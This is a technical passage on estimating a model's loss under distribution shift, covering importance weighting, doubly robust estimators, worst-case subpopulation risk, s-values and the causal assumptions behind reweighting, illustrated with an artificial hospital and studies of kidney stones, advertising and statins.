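The first part averages the predicted losses under the new policy, without weights. The second part uses weights to correct the predictions. When the predictions are accurate, the corrections are small, so large weights add less error. The standard error for the swapped policy is then 1.5 points, compared with 2.0 for the self-normalised estimate.

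As Bottou and colleagues point out, a better predictor mainly reduces the part of the interval due to sampling error. It does little for poorly explored conditions. If nobody in the data had a certain test, the estimate for patients who would have it is just m's prediction, with no correction.

### Error in the fitted old policy

The formulas above ignore random error in the estimate of the old policy. If doctors tested 10 of 1,000 similar patients, the underlying testing rate could easily be 0.7% or 1.3% instead of 1%, which would change a tested patient's weight from 50 to 71 or 38.

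Estimating the weights from the same sample does not always widen the interval. In the artificial hospital, a tester who estimates the two testing rates by counting the same 1,000 patients gets a standard error of 1.5 points for the swapped policy, even without a model of the loss. If the sample contains too many tested healthy patients, the estimated testing rate for healthy patients is also too high, which lowers the weights of those tested and offsets the excess. Weights based on the true rates do not adjust in this way.

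With a more complicated classifier, the tester can resample the patients with replacement, refit the classifier, recompute the score, and repeat this a few hundred times. The spread of the scores then includes the random error in the fitted policy, but not the systematic error from a classifier that omits an important variable or has the wrong form. If the classifier estimates a testing rate 10% too low, the tested patients' weights are 11% too high, and more records may not fix this. Fitting several reasonable classifiers and reporting the range of scores gives some idea of how much this error affects the score.

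A doubly robust estimate is less sensitive to errors in the weights, because its bias is the average of the error in the weight times the error in the predicted loss. Suppose patients whose weights are 11% too high make up 30% of the new distribution, and the model under test errs on 40% of them. The plain weighted average is then 1.3 points too high. If m predicts an error rate of 35% for these patients, the bias of the doubly robust estimate is 0.2 points.

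### Rare cases and absent ones

More data can fix a shortage of rare cases. To match the precision of N records drawn directly from the target distribution, the tester needs about N(1 + χ²) source records, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the target distribution from the source. If doctors test 1% of patients and the new policy tests everyone, matching the precision of 1,000 records collected under the new policy takes about 100,000 source records.

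If doctors never test a certain kind of patient, overlap fails and more records won't help. Clipping gives a valid interval for the missing part, and a predictor can extrapolate to it, but neither provides evidence about what would happen with those patients.

The data alone may not show whether testing was rare or impossible. If none of 300 similar patients had a test, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, so the tester has to ask whether a rule or a missing machine made testing impossible. A fitted classifier can also hide the difference, since logistic regression gives every patient a positive probability of a test, even if none was possible.

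### Diagnostics for each environment

The effective sample size does not show whether cases are missing from the sample. Chatterjee and Diaconis prefer the largest weight's share of the total, suggesting a threshold such as 1%, but they also construct an example where this fails. In it, one of a very large number of possible records accounts for about half of the new distribution. Until that record is sampled, all observed weights are equal and both diagnostics look excellent, but the average weight is only ½ instead of the expected 1.

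The table compares three environments, each simulated from 1,000 records. The first uses the swapped policy, and the second uses the policy that tests half the patients when doctors had tested 1%. In the third, doctors had tested half of the 900 adults and none of the 100 children, and the new policy tests half of everyone.

| Diagnostic | Rates swapped | Test was rare | Children never tested |
|---|---|---|---|
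| Average weight, all records | 1.00 | 1.00 | **0.95** |
| Lowest average weight in any group | 1.00 | 1.00 | **0.50** |
| Effective sample size | 479 | **40** | 976 |
| Largest weight's share of the total | 0.3% | **5%** | 0.1% |
| Fewest records for any decision in any group | 134 | **10** | **0** |

For each environment, the tester should report these figures beside the score and its interval, with separate figures for sick and healthy patients if the metric treats them separately. The tester should also report k̂ if the weights have a long tail, and the share of the new distribution that was discarded if the weights were clipped. The interval applies to an environment chosen in advance. If the tester picked the environment from many because it had the highest estimated error, the interval is too optimistic.

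## Searching for the environment in which the model does worst

A tester who tries a few plausible policies may miss the one that harms the model most, and a grid is impractical with more than a few parameters. The tester can instead search for the worst-case risk, which is the model's highest expected loss over a stated set of environments. If that risk is acceptable, the tester doesn't need to know which of those environments will occur. Otherwise, the environment found by the search shows what the model depends on.

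The worst-case error depends heavily on which environments the search includes. In the artificial hospital, the error is 25.2% in the source distribution and 84.6% under the worst possible testing policy, where doctors test every healthy patient and no sick one. No hospital would adopt that policy, so the search needs limits. Subbaswamy and colleagues limit the weight any record can have, while Thams and colleagues limit the parameters of a shift function.

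### The worst fraction of the records

Subbaswamy and colleagues ask the tester to choose a fraction, 1 − α, and then look for the subset of that size on which the model has the highest average loss. They select records only by W and Z, because otherwise the search would just collect the model's mistakes. In the artificial hospital, the worst quarter of the records would then all be misclassified patients, and no change in testing could produce that 100% error. They also require Z to have the same distribution in the subset as in the full data, so that only the policy changes.

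Let μ(W, Z) be the expected loss for records with given values of W and Z, and let a(W, Z), between 0 and 1, be the share of those records that the subset includes. The worst-case risk is

The worst-case risk R is the maximum of E_P[a(W, Z) · μ(W, Z)] / (1 − α) over all functions a that satisfy E_P[a(W, Z) | Z] = 1 − α at every Z.

This is still reweighting, with each record given the weight a / (1 − α). The constraint makes these weights average 1 at every Z, as they must for any new policy. The set therefore contains every policy whose weights never exceed 1 / (1 − α). For example, searching for the worst half of the records covers all policies with weights of at most 2. Capping the weights also limits the noise, since the effective sample size is at least about (1 − α)n.

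In the artificial hospital, W is the test order and Z is illness. The classifier does badly on healthy patients with a test and sick patients without one, so the search selects as many patients from both groups as it can.

| Fraction of records | Largest weight allowed | Healthy patients tested | Sick patients tested | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 25.2% |
| 80% | 1.25 | 33.6% | 66.4% | 30.6% |
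| 50% | 2 | 53.8% | 46.2% | 47.0% |
| 30% | 3.33 | 89.6% | 10.4% | 76.2% |
| 26% or less | 3.85 or more | 100% | 0% | 84.6% |

To show what fixing Z changes, Subbaswamy and colleagues use an example with two independent features, X₁ and X₂, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is 1 if X₁ > sin(2X₂) and 0 otherwise, so the true boundary between the classes is a wave. The model is a linear classifier, so its boundary is a straight line. They look for the worst 10% of records under a loss that penalises confident mistakes heavily.

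If both features can shift, the search selects the misclassified points furthest from the line, and the distribution of X₁ changes. If only P(X₂ | X₁) can shift, the search has to take a tenth of the records at every value of X₁. About 32% of records have X₁ above 1 or below −1. A sine never goes beyond those values, so X₂ has no effect on their labels, and a sensible linear classifier gets nearly all of them right. The search must keep these easy records in their original proportion, which lowers the worst-case risk.

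### Estimating the worst-case risk

The maximum runs over every possible selection rule a(W, Z), but it has an equivalent form that is much easier to estimate. Take any cut-off c(Z). Because a averages 1 − α at each Z,

E_P[a · μ] / (1 − α) = E_P[c(Z)] + E_P[a · (μ − c(Z))] / (1 − α).

The right-hand side is largest when the subset includes every record with μ above the cut-off and none below it. This selection has the required size if c(Z) is the α-quantile of μ(W, Z) among records with the same Z, which gives

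R = E_P[c(Z) + (μ(W, Z) − c(Z))₊ / (1 − α)],

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. For the worst half of the artificial hospital, the cut-off is 0 for healthy patients and 0.067 for sick ones. The two groups contribute 0.269 × 0.691 / 0.5 = 0.372 and 0.067 + 0.269 × 0.933 / 0.5 = 0.569, and their average is the 47.0% in the table.

With real data, the tester has to estimate both μ and c. Subbaswamy and colleagues do it as follows.

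1. Split the held-out records into folds. They used ten.
2. For each fold, use the other folds to fit a model m(W, Z) that predicts the loss.
3. On those same other folds, fit c(Z), the α-quantile of m given Z, by quantile regression.
4. For each record i in the fold, set aᵢ to 1 if mᵢ is above cᵢ and to 0 otherwise.
5. Average cᵢ + [(mᵢ − cᵢ)₊ + aᵢ(ℓᵢ − mᵢ)] / (1 − α) over all records.

The standard deviation of the quantity in step 5, divided by √N, gives the standard error.

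Without the term aᵢ(ℓᵢ − mᵢ), any bias in the predicted losses would go straight into the answer. Flexible models usually have such a bias, because the penalties that stop them from overfitting also flatten their predictions. With the term included, mᵢ cancels for every selected record, and step 5 becomes the average of

cᵢ + aᵢ(ℓᵢ − cᵢ) / (1 − α).

The predicted losses now affect the estimate only by determining which records are in the subset. Mistakes in this selection mostly involve records whose expected loss is close to the cut-off, so swapping them for the right ones hardly changes the average. A small error in the cut-off c also cancels, since a share 1 − α of the records is selected and raising c by a small amount t therefore adds t to the first term and subtracts t from the second.

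The remaining error is roughly the share of wrongly selected records times the error in the fitted functions. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that if the largest errors in m and c shrink faster than N^(−1/3), the estimate has root-N accuracy, meaning its error shrinks like 1/√N, as it would if the tester knew μ and c exactly. Many machine-learning methods can meet the N^(−1/3) condition but can't reach 1/√N themselves.

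Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) argue in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* that the proof is wrong and that the estimator doesn't appear to remove the first-order error, because it fits the cut-off separately instead of finding it by minimising on the evaluation fold. They may be right about the proof, but the cancellation above needs only a cut-off close to the true quantile and few records with expected losses exactly at the cut-off.

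A yes-or-no policy violates that last condition, because μ takes only two values at each Z. In the artificial hospital, healthy patients without a test all have the same expected loss, so the worst half of the healthy patients includes everyone with a test and a random 32% of those without one. Subbaswamy and colleagues break such ties by adding a random number between 0 and a small ε to each predicted loss. This raises the worst-case risk by at most ε, and they used ε = 0.00001.

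A poor model of the loss usually makes the result too optimistic. If m ranks the records badly but the subset still has the right size at every Z, the estimate is the evaluated model's error in a valid environment, but not the worst one. This is more likely with small fractions, because a smooth m may miss a rare group with high losses. Small fractions also leave few records to average. For example, an estimate for the worst 2% of 10,000 records uses only about 200.

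### Certificates and s-values

A tester who can't justify a particular fraction can start from the highest acceptable loss instead. Li and colleagues define a certificate of robustness as the smallest subpopulation size for which the worst-case loss is still acceptable. A small certificate is good because the model performs acceptably even on small groups. In the artificial hospital, with illness fixed and a limit of 30% error, the certificate is 82%, so leaving out less than a fifth of the patients can push the error above the limit.

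Li and colleagues search over subpopulations defined by chosen attributes, such as age and race, without holding any variable fixed. The cut-off is then a single number, and the worst-case loss is the average of the highest expected losses, known in finance as the conditional value-at-risk. The search doesn't need a list of groups, which matters in their example of predicting doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, because the error varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either alone. For these data they suggest a subpopulation size of 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over.

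They also bound their estimate's error for a finite sample. The bound is inversely proportional to the subpopulation's size. In one version of the bound, the complexity of the model that predicts the loss matters only insofar as it affects how well that model predicts losses on new records, so testers can use large neural networks.

A certificate still covers only some changes in the population. A size of 5% caps the weights at 20, so a type of patient that makes up 1% of the source could make up at most 20% of the new population. The certificate would not cover a specialist clinic where all the patients are of that type.

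In *The s-value*, Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2023) ask how small a shift could overturn a conclusion, measuring a shift's size by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D of the shifted distribution from the source. The s-value is the largest exp(−D) among distributions where the quantity of interest is zero. A value near 1 means a tiny shift is enough to overturn the conclusion, and 0 means no shift of the permitted kind can. The reciprocal of the s-value is exp(D) for the closest such distribution, which is roughly the number of records needed to reweight the source data to it.

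If the quantity is the mean of some variable U, the s-value is the minimum over λ of E_P[exp(λU)], which a computer can find by searching over one number. The nearest distribution that makes the mean zero has weights proportional to exp(λU), with λ set to the value that gives this minimum. For a model whose highest acceptable loss is r, the tester can set U = ℓ − r. For the artificial hospital and an error limit of 30%, the s-value is 0.994. Giving misclassified patients a weight of 1.19 and the others 0.94 raises the error to 30%.

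Those weights depend on the model's mistakes, so they may not match any change in the world. Gupta and Rothenhäusler therefore also define directional s-values, in which only the distribution of a chosen variable changes. The calculation is the same, except that it uses the average of U given that variable instead of U itself.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler illustrate this with a job programme from the 1970s that randomly assigned 722 people to receive help or not. The programme raised yearly earnings by an estimated $820. The s-value was 0.97 for age, 0.96 for earlier earnings and 0.91 for education, so a slightly different mix of participants could have made the average effect negative. It was 0 for marital status, because the estimated effect was positive for both married and unmarried people, so no mix of the two could make the average negative. The $820 estimate had a standard error of $492,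 so the conclusion was weak even without any shift. When they divided the participants into two groups that earlier researchers had defined, which differed in several characteristics, the estimated effect was +$1,637 in one and −$848 in the other.

Like the divergence it is based on, the s-value covers only distributions that overlap with the source. The directional version also assumes that the distribution of everything else, given the chosen variable, stays the same.

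### Approximating the loss for small shifts

With a shift function, the tester could compute the weighted loss for any δ and use an optimiser to search for the highest value. This is hard when δ has many parameters. The loss can have several peaks, and far from δ = 0 a few heavily weighted records make it erratic. Thams and colleagues instead approximate the loss with a quadratic function that has the same slope and curvature at the source distribution.

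The simplest case is a constant change δ in the log-odds of a yes-or-no decision. Let p be the probability of W = 1 given Z under the old policy, and let ε = W − p. The weight, as before, is

w = exp(δW) · (1 + exp(η)) / (1 + exp(η + δ)).

At δ = 0, its first derivative with respect to δ is ε and its second derivative is ε² − p(1 − p). The expected loss is E_P[w · ℓ], so its first two derivatives are

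G = E_P[ℓ · ε] and H = E_P[ℓ · (ε² − p(1 − p))].

At each Z, ε has mean 0 and ε² has mean p(1 − p), so both derivatives are averages of conditional covariances:

G = E_P[cov(ℓ, W | Z)] and H = E_P[cov(ℓ, ε² | Z)].

The approximation is then

E_δ[ℓ] ≈ E_P[ℓ] + Gδ + ½Hδ².

G is positive if the model tends to do worse on tested patients than on untested ones in the same circumstances. More testing then raises the loss.

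To estimate G and H, the tester fits one model that predicts W from Z and another that predicts ℓ from Z, then subtracts the predictions from the actual values to get residuals. G is the average product of the two residuals, and H is the average product of the loss residual and the squared residual of W. Neither calculation requires dividing by a small probability, the step that makes importance weights unstable.

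In the artificial hospital, G = −0.024 and H = 0.074. The next table compares the approximation with the exact error.

| Change in log-odds | Exact error | Approximate error |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 39.1% | 44.7% |
| −1 | 30.8% | 31.3% |
| +0.5 | 24.9% | 24.9% |
| +1 | 26.2% | 26.5% |
| +2 | 30.8% | 35.2% |
| +5 | 37.4% | 106% |

The approximation is good up to a change of about 1 in either direction. By +5 it gives an impossible error rate.

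With several parameters, G becomes a vector and H a matrix. The tester then looks for the δ that maximises Gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ while its length stays at or below a limit λ. This is the trust-region problem, which specialised algorithms solve quickly even when the quadratic has no single peak. If the solution has length λ, it satisfies

(νI − H)δ = G

for some number ν at least as large as H's largest eigenvalue. That usually reduces the search to a single number, however many parameters there are. The algorithms also work with one quadratic constraint of another shape, such as one that allows larger changes in testing than in treatment.

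Suppose the tester allows separate changes for healthy and sick patients in the artificial hospital, with λ = 1. The solution raises the log-odds of a test by 0.56 for healthy patients and lowers them by 0.83 for sick ones. The quadratic predicts an error of 38.5% under this shift. The exact error is 38.2%, almost the highest that a shift of this size can produce.

### Searching with noisy weights

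Thams and colleagues tested both kinds of search in a 2022 experiment with computer-generated faces, where 31 parameters controlled how often attributes such as baldness and lipstick occurred. They drew 100 validation sets of 1,000 images each and limited the length of δ to 2. On each set, they searched for the worst shift once with the quadratic approximation and once by directly maximising the weighted loss. They could then generate new images from each shifted distribution to measure the classifier's actual accuracy. Without a shift, its accuracy was 91.2%.

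| Average over 100 validation sets | Quadratic approximation | Maximising the weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy that the search predicted | 86.3% | 82.1% |
| Actual accuracy under the shift it found | 87.4% | 88.9% |
| Running time | 0.01 seconds | 2.14 seconds |

The direct search predicted a loss of 9 percentage points, but the shift it found lowered the classifier's performance by only 2.3 points. The quadratic search found a more harmful shift in 96% of the validation sets.

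When Thams and colleagues used the weights only to evaluate the shift found with the quadratic, the estimates were as accurate as the quadratic's own. The problem came from searching for the shift with the highest weighted estimate. Each estimate is the true loss plus some noise, so the search favours shifts where the noise happens to raise the loss. If 100 environments had the same true error and independent estimates with a standard error of 2 points, the highest estimate would on average be 5 points too high. The noise is larger far from δ = 0, so the optimiser is more likely to find exaggerated losses there. Thams and colleagues likewise suggest that the direct search overfits, settling on a poor δ in a region where the estimates are noisy.

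The quadratic reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since it also predicted a bigger loss than occurred. A tester can search on one half of the held-out data and use the other half to estimate the loss in the environment found. Ordinary confidence intervals are then valid because the search didn't use the second half. They apply only to the environment found, and the loss in the true worst environment may be higher.

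In a typical run, the largest changes in the shift included raising the share of older women who were bald from 5% to 11% and lowering the share of young women who wore lipstick from 92% to 87%. Neither attribute determines a person's sex, so the classifier was apparently relying on both. With λ = 8, accuracy fell by about 23 points on average, which again shows how much the result depends on the limit.

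### When the approximation fails

The quadratic uses the slope and curvature at the source distribution, so it fails if the curvature changes much on the way to the new one. Thams and colleagues prove that for a constant change in one policy, its error is at most

½δ² · max |H(t) − H|,

where H(t) is the curvature after a share t of the change and the maximum is over t from 0 to 1. The bound is 0 if the model's predictions of a number are all wrong by the same amount. The approximation is also exact for a linear model with squared loss when the data come from linear equations and only the mean of a normally distributed cause shifts.

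The quadratic approximation often fails when errors grow faster outside the usual range of the data. In a simulation where the features and the label depended on the square of the shifted variable, the approximation underestimated the loss. Ordinary weighting also underestimated it in a typical run, because the samples contained too few extreme records.

For a large shift in a measurement, a biased approximation may still be the better choice. The earlier calculation for a normal variable with variance 1, whose loss is the variable itself, gave a sampling variance that grows like δ² exp(δ²) under weighting. The quadratic is unbiased in that case and has a variance of

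(1 + 5δ² + 15δ⁴/4) / n.

This is about 9% of the variance under weighting for a shift of two standard deviations and about 0.1% for a shift of three, and the gap keeps widening as the shift grows.

For yes-or-no policies, weighting is usually more accurate than the quadratic approximation. When Thams and colleagues changed the log-odds of testing in their simulated hospital, the weighted estimate stayed close to the true loss while the quadratic approximation diverged from it. It is sensible to search with the quadratic approximation and then evaluate the result with weights, if the effective sample size is large enough.

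### Which environments are realistic

Thams and colleagues object that the worst fraction of the records can easily represent an absurd policy. In the artificial hospital, the worst subset at any fraction below 27% represents a policy of testing every healthy patient and no sick ones. This happens because doctors already test 27% of healthy patients and leave 27% of sick ones untested, so a smaller subset can consist entirely of these patients. A tester who asks for the worst 20% may expect a moderately unusual hospital without realizing that the subset represents this policy.

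The difficulty is that one fraction permits very different changes to different decisions. A testing rate p can move anywhere between

max(0, (p − α) / (1 − α)) and min(1, p / (1 − α)).

When the search selects the worst half of the records, a rate of 1% can rise only to 2%, whereas a rate of 50% can become anything from 0% to 100%. Raising the log-odds by 1 would instead change these rates to 2.7% and 73%. Clinicians can also discuss limits on testing rates more easily than limits on weights. Thams and colleagues imagine a conversation with clinicians in which such limits reduce the worst-case loss of accuracy from 59 points to 6.

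But those limits also exclude harmful changes that nobody thought of. The final set in that conversation only allows changes that shift the log-odds equally for all patients, and its highest error is 31%. If doctors at another hospital were no better than a coin toss at choosing whom to test, the error would be 44%. Simulating that policy never requires a weight above 1.86, so the search over the worst half of the records includes it, and the search's result of 47% is a valid upper limit on the error under that policy. The search also doesn't require a formula for how the change depends on age, history or anything else in Z.

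Thams and colleagues regard the approaches as complementary. Much of the disagreement is about which mistake is worse. A regulator deciding whether a model needs a warning label may prefer a set that is too large. A hospital choosing between two models may learn little from their errors under a policy that no hospital would adopt. If the subset search finds a much higher error than the parametric one, the tester can check which rates differ and ask clinicians whether such a change could happen.

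### Sets of causal mechanisms

Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025), in *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms*, build the set from causal equations whose coefficients can vary within limits. They study rules for choosing actions, such as how to encourage people to vote, and estimate the lowest average outcome a rule might produce. Each uncertain variable equals an intercept, plus a coefficient times each of its causes, plus noise. They fit these equations separately to different parts of the data, such as different cities, and use the smallest and largest value of each coefficient as its limits. An optimiser then finds the combination within those limits that gives the lowest average outcome.

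The method decides which equations may vary by testing whether a variable's distribution given its causes differs between datasets. Equations that appear stable stay fixed, which keeps the set of environments to search small. Because the method computes outcomes from equations instead of reweighting records, it can represent values that the data lack, but it needs a correct model of every mechanism that changes.

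Avery and colleagues compared their method with methods that allow any distribution within a given Kullback–Leibler divergence of the data. On synthetic data and on voting records from Michigan cities, their method's estimates of the worst outcome were closer to the worst observed. The estimates were also slightly better than those from the quadratic approximation of Thams and colleagues, in a comparison limited to the random rule used to collect the data. Wrong arrows in the causal graph made the estimates more variable. Although the method's estimates were more accurate on the voting data, the decision rules it produced there were no better than those from the divergence methods.

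Information about the target can also shrink the set of environments to search. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* points out that, in its linear model, a tester with unlabelled features from the target can compute an upper limit on the shift instead of guessing it. The model assumes that the label's own mechanism and the hidden confounders stay the same, so the limit doesn't cover changes to them.

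Without such information, someone still has to choose the size of the set, and recent work shows that results can suffer if it is too small or too large. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) trains maps between causal models to withstand shifts up to an assumed radius, and computes certified intervals for the results. In one experiment, the assumed radius was 0.2 but the real shift was 0.5. Intervals that also assumed a direction for the shift were 7.6 to 17.2 times narrower than those that did not, but their coverage was only 30%. In a related experiment, training for larger shifts helped up to a radius of 2, but training with a radius of 4 did much worse than the baseline.

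## The assumptions that make a reweighted dataset a valid simulation

The weights Q(W | Z) / P(W | Z) can be computed for any choice of W and Z, and the weighted records will represent some distribution as long as there is overlap. But that distribution may be one that no policy could produce. If W is the patient's age and Z is the test order, for example, the formula describes a hospital where ordering a test makes patients older, which is impossible. Whether a new policy would produce the weighted distribution is a causal question that depends on how the records came about.

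### Common causes of the decision and its consequences

The most demanding condition is that Z contains every common cause of the decision W and its consequences. Bottou and colleagues illustrate this with a 1986 study of 700 kidney stone patients, half of whom had open surgery and half a less invasive treatment. Surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and the less invasive treatment in 83%, but doctors mostly operated on large stones, which are harder to treat. Surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%).

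If we reweight these records to simulate operating on everyone, the predicted success rate is 78% with nothing in Z and 83% with stone size in Z. If we instead simulate giving everyone the other treatment, adding stone size lowers the prediction from 83% to 78%. Including stone size therefore reverses which policy is predicted to have the higher success rate.

That study's records included stone size, but the problem is much worse if nobody recorded the common cause. Suppose half of a hospital's sick patients are severe cases and half are mild. Doctors test 96% of the severe cases and 50% of the mild ones, or 73% of sick patients overall. Among tested patients, the model misses 2% of severe cases and 16% of mild ones. Nobody recorded severity, so Z is just illness. The tester wants to know what share of sick patients the model would miss if doctors tested all of them.

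Out of 100 sick patients, doctors tested 48 of the 50 severe cases and 25 of the 50 mild ones. The model misses 2% of the severe cases and 16% of the mild ones, so it misses 4.96 of the 73 tested patients, or 6.8%. Reweighting gives every tested sick patient a weight of 1 / 0.73 = 1.37 and every untested one a weight of 0. Because the tested patients all have the same weight, the predicted miss rate under the new policy of testing everyone is still 6.8%. The true rate is 9%, because the model would miss 1 of the 50 severe cases and 8 of the 50 mild ones.

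The prediction is too low because severe cases make up 66% of the weighted patients but only half of the sick. If the hospital had recorded severity, the weights would be 1.04 for severe cases and 2 for mild ones, and the estimate would be 9%. Without severity, the weights average 1, none exceeds 1.37, and 1,000 sick patients have an effective sample size of 730, so the usual diagnostics don't reveal the error. More data would narrow the interval around the estimate but wouldn't correct it.

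A recorded proxy can help account for an unrecorded common cause. In Bing's logs, users clicked the second advertisement on a page more often when the system had predicted a high click rate for the first (7.5%) than when it had predicted a low one (6.2%). When Bottou and colleagues split the pages by the predicted click rate of the second advertisement, the pattern reversed in both groups (4.8% against 5.1%, and 15.6% against 18.1%). They suspect that the common cause is the user's intention to buy something, which the logs don't contain but the predictions partly reflect. They don't fully trust the reversed pattern either, since other hidden causes could reverse it again.

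### What to put in Z

Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that, if there are no unobserved confounders, a tester can safely put into Z everything that W does not affect. Boyer and colleagues warn that including a variable can create confounding if it is an effect of two hidden causes, so including every variable recorded before the decision may not be safe.

For example, suppose a patient's past referral to a specialist depended on the family doctor's caution, which also affects testing, and on the patient's frailty, which also affects the outcome. Neither is recorded. Caution and frailty are unrelated in the whole population but related among referred patients, because a referred patient whose doctor rarely refers anyone was probably frail. Adding referral to Z therefore links testing to frailty.

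Subbaswamy and colleagues also give a version of their result for data with unobserved confounders, where Z includes the variables that share hidden causes with W. This works when those variables come before the decision. But in the severity example, the hidden cause connects the test order to the test result, which doesn't exist yet when the test is ordered, so a policy cannot depend on it.

### Factorisations that no policy could produce

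Ignoring a recorded common cause has the same effect as not having recorded it, but here the tester can see the damage. In the example from Thams and colleagues of a tester who overlooks age, the factorisation is

P(Y) · P(O | Y) · P(L, A | O, Y),

where A is age, and the tester replaces only P(O | Y). The last factor fixes the ages of tested and untested patients separately, so the age distribution of the sick becomes

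Q(O = 1 | Y = 1) · P(A | O = 1, Y = 1) + Q(O = 0 | Y = 1) · P(A | O = 0, Y = 1),

which depends on the testing rate. Suppose the severe cases above were instead patients over 65, with the same testing rates. Weighting to a policy of testing every sick patient would raise the share over 65 from 50% to 66%, and weighting to a policy of testing half of them would lower it to 37%. No testing policy can do that.

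One check is to compare the distributions of variables settled before the doctor decides, such as age or past illnesses, with and without the weights. They should match, apart from sampling error. If the weighted patients are older, age probably belongs in Z.

Thams and colleagues point out that a tester can still estimate the loss under a non-causal shift, or the worst-case loss over a set of such shifts. This may be the only option if nobody knows the causal structure. The result is then a stress test of the model and does not estimate the effect of a policy.

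Hidden causes also make the policy ambiguous. "Test 73% of sick patients" could mean that doctors keep favouring severe cases, or that they pick patients at random. Suppose the model misses every untested patient, as in the artificial hospital. It misses 32.0% of the sick under the existing policy, but 33.6% if doctors pick 73% of the sick at random, even though P(W | Z) is the same in both cases. *Vector incremental treatment effects* (2026) recommends the second reading, in which the decision does not depend on the hidden variable, given the recorded ones. Under that reading, even a policy with unchanged rates may not reproduce the average outcome in the data.

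### Stability, overlap, recording and reactions

The new policy must also leave the other factors, P(Z) and P(V | W, Z), unchanged. In the artificial hospital, the predicted error if doctors test everyone is 37.9%. But if the laboratory had to switch to a faster assay to handle the extra tests, and the new assay's results had twice the standard deviation, the error would be 41.3%. A tester who expects the switch can model the new assay, but the held-out records would contain no sign of it.

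Overlap has to hold for hidden groups as well as recorded ones. Even with a testing rate of 73%, some of the untested patients may have an unrecorded condition that rules out the test, in which case the data contain no test results for patients like them. Boyer and colleagues expect overlap to fail often in data collected for prediction, because the people who assemble it usually ignore who was eligible for treatment. Sometimes the data lack a whole setting. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of using emergency department records to test a model for intensive care, where things happen that cannot happen in an emergency department.

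Adding variables to Z makes the common-cause condition more plausible but overlap harder to satisfy, because each variable divides the patients into smaller groups. Even if overlap still holds, the smaller groups reduce precision. If doctors tested every severe case, adding severity to Z would remove the confounding, but the data would contain no untested severe cases with which to simulate a cut in testing.

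W and Z must also mean the same thing in both settings. If one hospital counts a test when the doctor orders it and another when the laboratory reports it, their recorded testing rates will differ even under the same policy. Outright recording errors require editing the records instead of weighting them. A single code may also cover several treatments, or only roughly indicate when treatment began. In a study of statins, Boyer and colleagues knew only that a participant had started between two examinations, so they picked a random month in between.

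Finally, people must not react to the new policy in ways that change the other factors. Bottou and colleagues call this the isolation assumption, meaning that what happens in one record does not affect the others. It is only roughly true of a search engine. One page of irrelevant advertisements does little harm, but after a few weeks of them users learn to ignore advertisements or go elsewhere, and advertisers change their bids. Bottou and colleagues therefore estimate what would have happened "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". They also randomised page views instead of users, which fits the assumption but means that the experiment could not show how a user responds to months of the new policy.

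They recommend watching for signs that the assumption is failing. Revenue is a poor guide because it can be raised temporarily at users' expense. They therefore also track how relevant human judges find the advertisements and how much value advertisers get for their money. In a hospital, doctors might examine patients less carefully once everyone gets a blood test, and the extra tests might delay results for all patients.

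### Policies that change the label

Ordering a blood test does not change whether a patient has sepsis at that moment, but treatment can prevent the event that the model predicts. If a model warns of a heart attack and the doctor prescribes a statin that prevents it, a good warning looks like a false alarm in the records. The label is then a consequence of W, so it can't be part of Z.

Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, show that ordinary predictions can be misleading here. They fitted a standard model of cardiovascular risk to UK patient records and applied it to a hypothetical 65-year-old woman with diabetes and raised blood pressure. Her predicted ten-year risk was 17.7% with blood pressure drugs and 15.3% without them. The drugs lower risk, but doctors prescribe them to people who are already at higher risk.

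Counterfactual performance is how well the predictions would match the outcomes if everyone followed a stated treatment policy. For a policy that gives everyone treatment a, Boyer and colleagues define the mean squared error as

ψ(a) = E[(Yᵃ − f(X))²],

where Yᵃ is the outcome that a person would have under treatment a. The records show this outcome only for people who received a. If overlap holds, if Z contains the common causes, and if the recorded outcome of someone who received a really is Yᵃ, then

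ψ(a) = E[1(W = a) / P(W = a | Z) · (Y − f(X))²].

This is the usual importance weight for a policy that always chooses a. To evaluate predictions of risk without statins, the tester gives statin users a weight of 0. A non-user whose probability of remaining untreated was 80% gets a weight of 1.25.

An ordinary test score can favor a model that would be much less accurate in the population of interest. Boyer and colleagues simulated data in which about half the people received a treatment that lowered the outcome by 3 units. They fitted one model to the unweighted training records and another to records weighted to represent people without treatment. On ordinary test data, the first model had the lower mean squared error, 2.9 against 5.5. If nobody had received treatment, the errors would have been 3.6 and 1.0, and weighting the test records recovered both figures.

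The results were less clear when Boyer and colleagues used real data. They started with 4,149 eligible participants in a US heart study and dropped those who were lost to follow-up or died of something else first. They held out half of the rest to estimate how well a standard risk model would perform if nobody took statins. The ordinary mean squared error was 0.069. Weighting gave 0.109, a model of the loss gave 0.086, and the doubly robust combination of the two gave 0.090. The last three estimates should agree, apart from sampling error, if the models behind them are correct, so Boyer and colleagues conclude that at least one of those models may be wrong.

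#### Treatment that changes over time

Doctors often reconsider treatment. A person without statins today may start next year because their cholesterol has risen. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, evaluate predictions for policies such as "never treat" in two steps. They follow each person only until that person departs from the policy, and discard the rest of the follow-up. Then they weight those who remain by

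w(t) = ∏ₛ 1 / P(Wₛ = aₛ | earlier treatment, measurements up to visit s),

where the product runs over all visits s up to time t. If someone's chances of remaining untreated at three visits were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the weight is 1 / 0.36 = 2.8. That person stands in for 1.8 similar people who started treatment.

The tester has to estimate the treatment probabilities from the latest measurements at each visit. Treatment after the first visit affects cholesterol at the second, which in turn affects both the next treatment decision and the outcome, so a single treatment model based on the first visit is not enough. The tester also has to estimate the probabilities from the test data, because doctors may have treated patients differently where the model being tested was developed.

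A common shortcut is to keep only the people who followed the policy and leave out the weights. In simulations by Keogh and van Geloven, this made a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated for the policy of never treating, and exaggerated how well it ranked people. They also simulated data that violated the assumptions behind the weights. The weighted estimates were then biased too, but less than the shortcut's estimates in 58 of 64 comparisons.

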